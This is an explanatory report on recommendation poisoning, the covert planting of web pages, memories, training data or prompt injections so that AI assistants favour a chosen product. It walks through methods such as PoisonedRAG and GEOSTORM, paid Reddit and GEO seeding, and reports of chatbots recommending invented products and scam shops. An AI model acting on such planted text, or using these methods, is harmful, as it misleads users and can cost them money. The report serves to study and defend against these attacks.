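# Recommendation poisoning: how advice from language models is manipulated and how to detect it

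## What is recommendation poisoning, and where can it enter?

Recommendation poisoning means secretly planting text, instructions or data so that a language model favours a product, source or view that the attacker has chosen. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. People ask these assistants which antivirus program to install or where to eat in Austin, and a typical answer names only a handful of the hundreds of options, so being included is worth money. The *target* is whatever the attacker wants in the answer, such as a product, company, source or claim.

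Recommendation poisoning grew out of search-engine spam and fake ratings on shopping sites. Site owners have long stuffed pages with repeated keywords, bought links to look popular and hidden white text on white backgrounds to climb the search results. Google's spam policies ban these tricks. On May 15, 2026, Google made explicit that the policies also cover attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers, without adding new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The old tricks moved a page up a list that users still had to read, whereas an assistant gives them a shortlist with the reasons already written.

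### One question, from training to answer

Suppose a person with asthma asks an assistant for an air purifier under $200. A good answer depends on facts that can be checked. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 600 shopping requests. Of these, 100 are about home air purifiers, with requirements such as a true HEPA filter (a grade that has to trap very fine particles), enough capacity for the room and no ozone. Now suppose a seller offers a $180 purifier whose filter is only "HEPA-like". That purifier is the target, and the seller has several chances to get it into the answer.

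The earliest entry point is training, long before anyone asks the question. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from general text; in fine-tuning, developers use smaller, later stages to shape its behaviour. Both can leave the model with associations between brands and qualities that affect its answers. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, an OpenAI help page, lists the factors that decide which products appear, including what the model generates before it considers any new search results. The seller could spread praise of the purifier across the web and hope that a developer collects it for training, or slip examples into a fine-tuning dataset that others download. A subtler attack installs a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a particular word, topic or pattern. If the trigger were asthma, the model would give sound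 advice until somebody mentioned it.

Every conversation also starts from a system prompt, the standing instructions of the company that runs the assistant, which users usually do not see. Outside sellers normally cannot change this prompt, but a retailer with its own shopping assistant can, and a single line favouring the house brand would affect every conversation.

Saved memories are facts or instructions that an assistant stores and applies in later conversations. In the purifier example, a useful memory would be that the user has asthma. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may draw on memories when it writes a search query, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* says that the shopping tool also uses memory to personalize its buyer's guides. The assistant can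 use a planted memory in the same way. If the user once clicked a link that opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in, and that prompt made the assistant store the seller as trustworthy, the memory could bias the purifier answer weeks later. Planted text can also enter through the question itself, when a user pastes in a ready-made prompt without reading all of it.

Next the assistant searches. Retrieval means fetching outside text, such as search results, and giving it to the model with the user's question. The searches often don't use the user's words. Google explains in a guide for website owners that its model sends several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, also produces searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The purifier question might become one search about asthma, another about filter grades and a third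 about prices.

The seller cannot predict those queries, but that gives only weak protection. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source deep-research agents, which run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. Between 17 and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, meaning pages the public can write on, such as Reddit threads. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had such a page that the agent retrieved for more than one question. So by commenting in a thread that agents retrieve repeatedly, the seller can get the text in front of the model for some purifier questions without guessing the wording of a search.

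Poisoning can also enter through product data. OpenAI takes prices and descriptions from outside providers and merchants, and says it does not verify reviews or ratings, so the seller could misdescribe the filter or buy good reviews. If a shop's own recommender (the software behind "customers also bought") picks the candidates, fake purchases and ratings can raise the purifier's ranking before a language model is involved.

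The system prompt, memories, question and retrieved pages all enter the model's input as text. A page may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction although the user did not intend it. Or it may contain no instructions and only praise the purifier for being quiet, while omitting its filter grade.

### Where the definition stops

Poisoning is deliberate, so it does not include ordinary errors. Assistants can give bad advice without an attacker. When Wen and colleagues gave three models unaltered sources, the top recommendation failed to meet at least one of the user's stated requirements in 23 to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues recount how Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke, which was not written to promote glue.

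Bias can also enter a report without anyone planting it. OmniThink, one of the three agents in the same experiments, retrieved a single YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic. Any preference in that video could influence all 11 reports.

Poisoning is also covert, so labelled advertising does not count. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers and always carry a sponsored label, and on its help pages that ads run on systems separate from the chat model. On those terms, the user can see who paid. Advertising may be harder to distinguish from poisoning in newer formats. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was testing ads that open a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. A user who clicks has seen an ad, but the sponsored agent's advice comes in the same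 form as an unsponsored agent's.

OpenAI has also changed its wording on ordinary product results. In an earlier copy of *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, it stated that its partnerships did not influence these results. The newer copy keeps the statement that the results are not ads but drops the one about partnerships. This change is not evidence of paid placement, but if a payment did move a product up without a label, that would count as recommendation poisoning.

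Recommendation poisoning is hardest to distinguish from honest marketing. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it, and it may be truthful or deceptive. A manufacturer that publishes its filter certificate in clear language is doing GEO but not poisoning, and Google's guide encourages this kind of work. Truthful GEO also seems to do little damage. Wen and colleagues rewrote sellers' pages for poorly suited products in a fixed format that kept the supported claims and the relevant drawback. The share of answers with such a product in the top three rose by only 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points across three models.

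A lot of text is slanted without being outright false. One of Wen and colleagues' attacks kept the line about the product's drawback, but added claims about awards and popularity and made the product more prominent. The unsuitable product still reached the top three in 79.3% of answers from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. Checking that a page admits its product's flaw is therefore not enough to show that the page is harmless.

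Wen and colleagues judge a rewrite by its outcome, calling it harmful if it promotes a product that is worse than the best one available or that fails a firm requirement. Google gives more weight to purpose. Under its guide, creating separate pages for every variant of a query is a violation if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Yet Google says only that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web is less helpful than it might seem. The two tests give different results when a seller covertly promotes a purifier that really is the best choice under $200, because the seller's purpose is manipulative but no buyer gets a worse purifier. This is still recommendation poisoning, since the planting is deliberate and hidden, but how much harm it does is a separate question.

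Researchers also disagree about what "poisoning" covers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to attacks on training or fine-tuning, while Microsoft uses "AI Recommendation Poisoning" for planted memories. These narrower senses suit engineers, who have to repair one component at a time. The broad sense is based on the effect on the user, since the person with asthma gets the same wrong filter whichever way the text came in.

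### How the ways in compare

| Way in | Who can use it | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and product data | Site owners and merchants; on user-generated content, almost anyone | Everyone whose question leads an assistant to that text | While the text stays online and search engines rank it well | Remove the text or demote the page |
| Saved memory | Anyone who gets a user to click a link or paste a prompt | One user | Until someone deletes it | Delete the entry |
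| System prompt | The operator, or an intruder in its systems | Every user of that assistant | Until the operator changes it | Edit the prompt |
| Training data | Anyone whose text enters the training set, or who supplies a dataset or finished model | Everyone who uses the model, and perhaps models derived from it | Possibly the model's whole life | Retrain, or replace the model |
| A shop's recommender data | Anyone who can open accounts and leave ratings | Shoppers at that shop | Until the shop cleans its data | Remove false activity and update the recommender |

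Much of the recent research concerns editable web pages because they are easy to change and have wide reach. STORM and Co-STORM, two of the agents that Zhang and colleagues ran, had 37 recurring user-generated pages in common, so one edit could affect both. It is much less clear how long such an edit would last, because moderators may delete it or search engines may drop the page, and Zhang and colleagues measured neither. They do cite an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

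Poisoning is harder to introduce through training, and harder to remove afterwards. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training itself and hands over the finished model. They treat persistence as a separate property to measure, because planted behaviour can survive further fine-tuning on clean data. A user who suspects a bad memory can delete it in the settings, but a trained model has no list of entries to delete.

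### Two measures

Experiments on retrieved text have to separate two events: the planted text reaching the model, and the model acting on it. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the text arrives. The mention rate is the share of answers that name the target, and the conditional mention rate is the same share counted only over runs with exposure. If the target never appears without exposure, then

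mention rate = exposure rate × conditional mention rate.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack by adding about 13 words to one page's search-result snippet, without changing the live web. With Co-STORM, the exposure rate was 60.6% and the conditional mention rate was 50.6%, which multiply to give a mention rate of 30.7%. The mention rate alone can hide changes in the other two. With OmniThink, poisoning a whole forum or subreddit instead of one page raised exposure from 57.4% to 86.4%, but the conditional mention rate fell from 37.8% to 23.1%, so the overall mention rate fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0%.

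The formula works there because the targets were fictional, and no report named one without exposure. A real purifier can be mentioned on its merits or because of the model's training. The formula then needs a second term, the share of runs without exposure multiplied by the mention rate in those runs, and the raw mention rate no longer measures what the attacker achieved.

The other measure, uplift, is the rate under attack minus the rate in an unpoisoned control, in percentage points. Wen and colleagues used the top-three rate, the share of answers that place the target among the first three recommendations. For Gemma, it was 3.4% with the truthful rewrite and 79.6% on average across eight realistic attacks, an uplift of 76.2 points. The control matters even more for errors that models make without being attacked. Gemma's top pick broke a firm requirement in 75.6% of attacked cases, but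 also in 16.9% of control cases, where poisoning was not the cause.

The rates from the two studies are not directly comparable because Wen and colleagues placed the slanted page in the model's input in every attacked run, whereas the 30.7% for Co-STORM includes runs in which the planted words never reached the model. If the slanted page had reached Gemma in only 60% of runs, and the other runs had matched the control rate, the top-three rate would have been about 49% and the uplift about 46 points.

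## Is it happening outside laboratories, and how have companies and regulators responded?

The experiments described so far either simulated the planted text or put it directly into the model's input. On the live web, an attacker has to publish a page and wait for an assistant to retrieve it. Two media investigations in early 2026 found that the wait can be a day or less.

### The hot-dog champion and the wristband

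In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article ranking tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Writing it took about 20 minutes, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). The article cited a South Dakota championship that never took place, and it ranked Germain first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. Germain posted it on a personal website with little traffic. Within 24 hours Google's AI and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not present it as fact, but one journalist's trial is too small to rank the chatbots by.

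Germain repeated the trick with an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for such officers during the recording, Google's AI Overview (the summary above the search results) described two officers Germain had made up.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, staged a similar test for its annual consumer-rights show on March 15, 2026. At its request, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement" sensors. The insider promoted it with the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program bought openly on a Chinese shopping site. According to China Media Project, a research group, the program produced and spread reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts.

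After more than a dozen articles went online, two chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 wristband when asked about smart wearables. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that both did so within hours, while China Media Project reports that one did so within hours and several platforms did three days later. The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots soon began to say that Apollo-9 was not a real product.

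News reports did not name the two chatbots. ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said that similar techniques did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply may be true without addressing the problem. The planted articles reach a model through retrieval, so a model whose reasoning is intact can still recommend a fictional wristband if the pages it retrieves describe one.

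### Why these were easy cases

Nothing else on the web contradicted either claim. No other page ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, so a search was almost certain to return Germain's article, and the model had nothing to compare it with. Getting the Apollo-9 recommended was somewhat harder, since real wristbands competed with it, but no reviewer had tested one, so no page disputed its specifications. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Straits Times that niche topics are easy to manipulate because the AI has very little data on them.

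A failed attempt to repeat Germain's test suggests that competition from other pages matters. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the AI kept naming Germain. Germain attributes this to the BBC article and a few blog posts, which had by then repeated the original story. The BBC article said the story was false, so if Germain is right, even a debunking can help keep a false claim in the AI's answers.

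Chatbots have done much better on false claims that someone has already disputed. They did surprisingly well on 30 questions that the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The questions were based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that NewsGuard had fact-checked.

Most shopping questions fall between these extremes. There are plenty of independent pages about air purifiers, but perhaps none about one seller's $180 model. Fractl, a marketing agency, tested an invented company, and models recommended it in up to 100% of runs, as ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026. That was the highest result, not a typical one, and a fictional company again has no bad reviews. Fractl also found that about half of the suggested brands changed when it asked the same question twice, so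 a screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence of how often an assistant gives it.

### What the services cost

Complaints about the trade in China predate the television show. *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records investigations from November 2025 into undisclosed paid promotion in chatbots' answers.

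After the show, the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone found GEO services openly for sale on Taobao and JD.com, two large Chinese shopping sites. Three-month subscriptions cost 3,600 yuan ($520) to 32,800 yuan ($4,765), according to China Media Project's account of the report. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. The founder of one GEO firm said that businesses all practice AI poisoning while hoping their rivals won't.

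Some buyers sell real products. Chinese media reported that a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package and came first during that time when users asked several assistants to recommend boiler brands. The method was to generate articles around relevant keywords and post them from thousands of accounts. This case is closer to everyday shopping than Apollo-9, but it has no control, so it is unclear where the manufacturer would have ranked otherwise.

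GEO vendors also try to influence investors. In August 2026 Caixin Global reported that, according to a GEO executive, listed companies and their public-relations firms meet with vendors before earnings announcements. The vendors record how chatbots answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then write material that supports the company's preferred account and post it on platforms that AI systems draw from. Clients use the service to push down bad news about themselves or to plant damaging information about competitors. It costs roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

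The vendors guarantee that 80 to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. This sales claim is far above the mention rates in Zhang and colleagues' simulated attacks. Still, a small company's results may attract little independent coverage, which would make AI answers about them easier to manipulate.

Market size estimates are not much help in judging how common manipulation is. According to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, the research firm iiMedia put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025 and forecast $91.9 billion by 2030. Caixin Global cites a forecast of $7.3 billion by 2031 from another firm, Global Info Research. The forecasts differ more than twelvefold, so the firms are probably not measuring the same thing, and GEO spending also includes honest work.

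Western agencies sell placement on Reddit, which chatbots often cite. One charges at least $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM creates Reddit content for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the startup's posts within a day of their creation (The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026). Some of Ahmed's customers in niche industries have also gained citations by creating subreddits where they both promote themselves and act as moderators.

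### Fake shops in chatbots' answers

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the largest of these tests on real brands, which concerned where to buy rather than what to buy. In September 2026 Podqi, which sells counterfeit protection to brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It asked which websites were best for buying each brand, whether the brand shipped abroad and what its regional sites were, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds.

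Podqi found a risky site in about 9% of the answers, counting any appearance, even in a warning. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% advised against it. So roughly 5% of all answers, or about 350, recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers with a risky site.

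Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about international delivery and regional sites, at 16% of answers, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Some answers named regional shops for brands that had none. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which is consistent with the idea that errors are more likely when there is little coverage of a brand.

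None of this proves poisoning. The sites Podqi classed as risky include shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may have nobody running it, although a fraudster could later take it over and receive the shoppers the chatbot sends there. A model can also make up a web address without any help from an attacker. Even a real scam shop may have been built to deceive people using ordinary search engines rather than to influence language models. To prove poisoning, an investigator would have to find the page that led to the recommendation and show that someone planted it to influence AI systems. Removing the page should then make the recommendation disappear or become rarer.

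Podqi also has a commercial interest in the problem, and it used prepared questions instead of real shoppers' conversations. Its results do not show how many people clicked or lost money. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The chatbots may have improved, or the drop may only reflect how much their answers vary from run to run.

In another case, from June 2026, Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to cloned shops of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot reported that the clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Here too, researchers only suspect that AI poisoning helped the clones get into the answers, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*.

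### What the companies have done

Google's main response was to clarify its spam policy in May 2026. According to Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions, the policy used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating Search "into ranking content highly", and it now uses the phrase "featuring content prominently". The change followed the BBC's investigation, but Google says it was already enforcing these rules, according to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). Google can demote or remove an offending page from its own results, but the policy does not bind other search services, so an assistant that uses one of those may still retrieve the page.

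Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it, and they gave similar replies about Podqi's findings. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate. Caixin Global reports that in China, Tencent has added several layers of filtering to its Yuanbao assistant, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. Caixin gives no success rate for either measure.

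Reddit has tried to remove spam where it is posted. On July 6, 2026, it announced that improved automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier. Reddit attributed the increase in spam caught to better detection, not to any meaningful rise in spam. It now checks accounts as people create them and uses language models to find coordinated fake enthusiasm. Community moderators made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025.

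These removals also harm honest users. Moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about self-experimentation, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media, they said that companies selling such treatments were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the text. The moderators were also worried about the safety of these treatments and where people obtained them, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*. The ban also prevents members with real experience of the treatments from starting threads about them.

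Moderation also has to be quick. If ChatGPT can cite a post within a day, removing it on the third day is too late for everyone who asked in between. Reddit has removed some of the posts that Ahmed's agency had managed to get cited. Ahmed's response was to keep publishing, so that new posts are available when moderators remove the old ones.

### Laws in force and proposals

China had no regulation specifically about GEO in March 2026, but several existing laws reach the practice. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from a network of advertising lawyers, lists the main ones:

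- The Advertising Law bans false or misleading claims and requires advertisers to identify advertising as such.
- The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions and the manipulation of reputations.
- The Consumer Rights Protection Law gives buyers a right to truthful information.
- Rules on generative AI from 2023 and on recommendation algorithms from 2022 place duties on the companies that run these systems, such as security assessments and registering their algorithms.

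Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit. GALA thinks they could easily cover mass-producing fabricated promotion. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, has called GEO "stealth advertising" that may already break the Advertising Law because it carries no label. Another professor, Zhao Binghao, told Caixin that legislators wrote the advertising and competition laws for traditional media. Zhao thinks it is still unsettled what counts as GEO abuse, who is liable for it and what the penalties should be.

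Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China wants a law against deliberately polluting AI data sources and a "white list" of trusted sources. Other proposals would add clauses on AI poisoning to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, restart work on a national AI law, require AI content to be traceable, and rate GEO providers for credibility. GALA expects action because a similar exposé of targeted advertising a decade ago was followed by several years of enforcement and a major revision of the Advertising Law.

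A white list would make it harder to promote an invented wristband, but it would also give its keeper power over which views chatbots repeat. China Media Project argues that Chinese officials now describe "AI poisoning" in the Communist Party's language about ideological threats. In its view, real harm to consumers can help justify excessive restrictions.

In the United States and the European Union, general consumer law covers the most blatant methods. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist, including AI-generated reviews. It also bans businesses from presenting review sites they control as independent. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to pose as consumers,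 commission false reviews, or pay for promotion in editorial content without disclosing it.

Neither the US rule nor the EU directive mentions text planted for a language model to retrieve. Both would still apply if the purifier seller invented satisfied customers, because the reviews would be false whether a person or a model read them. They fit less well when praise is accurate but selective, or when a company ranks itself first on its own blog. An assistant may repeat that ranking without saying who wrote it, which a visitor to the blog could see. The EU directive also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking, but when a seller pays an agency to post on forums, the search service receives no payment to disclose.

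The liability of the assistant's own operator is less certain. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Germain suggests that this protection may not extend to a chatbot, because the company is then addressing the user directly, but does not present this as settled law. Such liability would give operators a stronger reason to check what their assistants retrieve.

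### How common is it?

The evidence from outside laboratories shows that poisoning is possible, quick and for sale, but not how many real answers it changes. Podqi counted risky shops in a known number of answers, whatever had caused the shops to appear. Reddit's figure of 25,000 items a day covers all spam, including spam unrelated to chatbots. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best of something, drew in about 44% of cases on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. This measures self-promotion, much of it published openly under the company's own name. Microsoft's count of links that plant saved memories comes closer to measuring poisoning, since each link is a deliberate attempt, but it covers only one method.

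A reliable estimate of how common recommendation poisoning is would require a sample of the questions people ask, a record of the pages behind each answer, and evidence of who wrote those pages and why. Companies such as OpenAI and Google are best placed to supply the questions and the pages. The writers' motives are harder to establish, because a paid recommendation on a forum can look exactly like a sincere one. The known cases may also be atypical, since journalists staged the two best-documented ones, and sellers who hide their planted recommendations well are unlikely to be counted.

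## How does planted text reach an assistant that searches the web?

Planted text has no effect until a model reads it, so the attacker must first get it retrieved. Early experiments made this easy. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an assistant looks up answers in a fixed store of documents, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a company's internal files. They let the attacker add texts to the store. A program called the retriever converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then passes the texts closest to the question (five in these experiments) to the language model.

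A planted text must be similar enough to the question to be among the five texts retrieved (the retrieval condition), and it must lead a model that reads only this text to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues built each text by joining a copy of the question to a short false passage that GPT-4 wrote to support the wrong answer. The copy gets the text retrieved because it matches the question exactly.

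Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 test questions when a store of 2.7 million texts contained five such texts per question. The rate ranged from 88 to 99% across eight models and three stores. Neither the question nor the false passage worked as well alone. The retriever picked all of the planted texts when they contained only the question, but PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer in 3% of cases. With only the false passage, the retriever picked about half of them and the rate was 69%.

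The 97% figure comes from a test in which the attacker supplied five texts, the model read five, and about 96% of what it read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than ones with the correct answer. The attacker also has to know each question in advance and write separate texts for it. The results do not carry over directly to recommendations, because each test question had one correct answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

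### Why the live web is harder

The purifier seller cannot write to a search engine's index, so the seller's page has to match searches that the assistant words itself and outrank competing pages. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded what ChatGPT searched for between March and July 2026. They put 80 questions to ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 20 times each, and none of the 1,600 runs searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of runs searched only in English. Copying the question into the planted text, which worked well in a fixed store, would not have exactly matched any of these searches.

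Results also change from run to run. On average, the 20 runs of one question brought in 132 different pages, and 44.5% of these appeared only once. Two runs shared about 29% of their pages and 40% of their sites. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports variation in other assistants too, with an overlap in cited sites of about 30% for Gemini and 50% for Perplexity.

Still, ChatGPT retrieved 7.7% of the pages, or roughly ten per question, in at least 14 of the 20 runs. It was also more likely to cite pages it retrieved often.

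The more an assistant searches, the more chances it has to retrieve planted text. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking averaged about 12 searches per answer, spread over about three rounds. According to *FORGE* (2026), text that a deep-research agent retrieves early can also shape its research plan, so planted text can affect what the agent searches for later.

### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how often the same editable pages come up when a question is reworded. They chose seed questions, such as how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service or where to have brunch in Detroit, and had GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times, varying the grammar, formality and urgency. The test covered 11 topics with 11 to 33 questions each, 176 in all.

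Their recurrence score measures how much of a topic a single page reaches:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ questions in the topic.

If an agent retrieves the same Reddit thread for 6 of 11 wordings of the purifier question, the thread's score is 6/11, or about 0.55. The YouTube video that OmniThink retrieved for every product-comparison question has a score of 1. The score doesn't measure how high the page ranked or whether the agent used it.

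Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if the agent retrieves it for at least two questions in a topic. STORM retrieved 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM's total is high partly because it retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with 6 for OmniThink.

These pages were spread unevenly across topics. Two topics, cancelling Xfinity and cancelling Amazon Prime, accounted for 84 of STORM's 163 pages, while no agent had more than one for weight-loss supplements. The two cancellation topics contain 33 and 22 questions, so a page had more chances to appear twice there than in a topic with 11. Most questions in a topic reword one or a few requests, so a high score shows that a page keeps appearing for those requests, but it may not appear for other questions on the same subject.

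### An attack that changed no live page

To test the attack without misleading real users, Zhang and colleagues wrote GEOSTORM, a program that sits between the agent and the search engine. Only when a real Google search returned a page chosen for poisoning did GEOSTORM add the planted words to the result before passing it to the agent. The words promoted invented services such as restaurants, dating apps and roadside-assistance firms.

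In the main experiment, the agents read only search snippets of about 25 words, and the attack added about 13 words to the end of a snippet. A separate experiment used whole Reddit threads. In the table, the citation rate is the share of all reports that cite a poisoned page.

| Agent | What the attack changed | Exposure rate | Citation rate | Conditional mention rate | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
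| Co-STORM | One page's snippet | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages' snippets | 66.1% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Three full threads | 35.7% | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | One page's snippet | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three pages' snippets | 87.5% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Three full threads | 75.6% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | One page's snippet | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
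| OmniThink | Three pages' snippets | 78.7% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Three full threads | 61.7% | 46.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Of 100 Co-STORM runs with one poisoned snippet, about 31 produce a report that names the target. In 39, the planted text never reaches the model, and in the other 30, it does but the report leaves the target out.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the main obstacle to an attack. This holds for citations in Co-STORM, which cited the poisoned page in every run that retrieved it, but less so for recommendations. With STORM, the attack failed for lack of exposure in about 24% of runs and failed after exposure in about 39%, so how the model used the text mattered more.

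The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51% as the share of reports that "cited" the planted text, but the tables show that this range is the conditional mention rate. Among all reports, 34 to 61% cited the poisoned page and 22 to 37% named the target. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the abstract's version. The highest mention rate in any of the snippet tests was 51.4%, when the attack covered a whole subreddit or forum and STORM wrote the reports.

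Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose which pages to poison based on what each agent had retrieved for these same questions, and they gave the model that wrote the planted text 80% of the wordings. A real attacker would have to estimate both from trial searches. In the snippet test, the researchers also assumed that the search engine would include the planted words in its snippet, although a snippet shows only a small part of a page. Always placing the planted words last worked against the attacker, since a comment with many upvotes would appear higher in the thread.

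### Short comments, full threads and topics that resisted

Zhang and colleagues tested seven lengths of text on the Xfinity topic. With eight words, Co-STORM cited the page in every exposed run but named the target in only 15% of them. With one sentence of about 21 words, the conditional mention rate was 100% for Co-STORM, 89% for STORM and 50% for OmniThink. Lengthening the text to as many as 131 words brought no further gain.

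The smaller differences between lengths are unreliable. Co-STORM's conditional mention rate was 72% with 13-word texts in this test, but 41% in the main experiment on the same topic with texts of about the same length.

Full threads are a harder test of the attack because other text surrounds the planted text. Zhang and colleagues took archived Reddit threads with a median length of about 1,000 words and added roughly 130 words to the end of each. The additions made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of all the text retrieved, yet 30 to 53% of exposed reports named the target. For Co-STORM, the paper reports little change from the rate with a single poisoned snippet. Three poisoned snippets are a fairer comparison, and the rate with full threads was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than that for each agent, so the surrounding text weakened the attack but did not stop it.

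OmniThink resisted the planted text best in both settings. Unlike Co-STORM, which takes in every snippet, it cuts pages into pieces and gives the model only the three that best match each section of the report, so the planted piece is sometimes left out.

The topic mattered as much as the agent. In the supplement topics, the planted text almost never reached the agents because so few editable pages recurred. For cryptocurrency, it reached them but seldom worked. Depending on the agent, 0 to 30% of exposed reports named the invented coin, while 45 to 100% of those about roadside assistance named an invented alternative to AAA, the American roadside-assistance club. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models treat an unknown coin more cautiously than an unknown towing service. The attack's success rate was also low, at 14 to 18%, when the user asked which of two named vacuum cleaners was better,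 perhaps because that question leaves little room for a third product.

Reports of real attacks on supplement forums prompted Zhang and colleagues to test Co-STORM with 460 questions. They adapted the questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take compounds with little evidence behind them, such as certain peptides, and planted a recommendation for a compound that does not exist. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 99 runs, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the fake compound.

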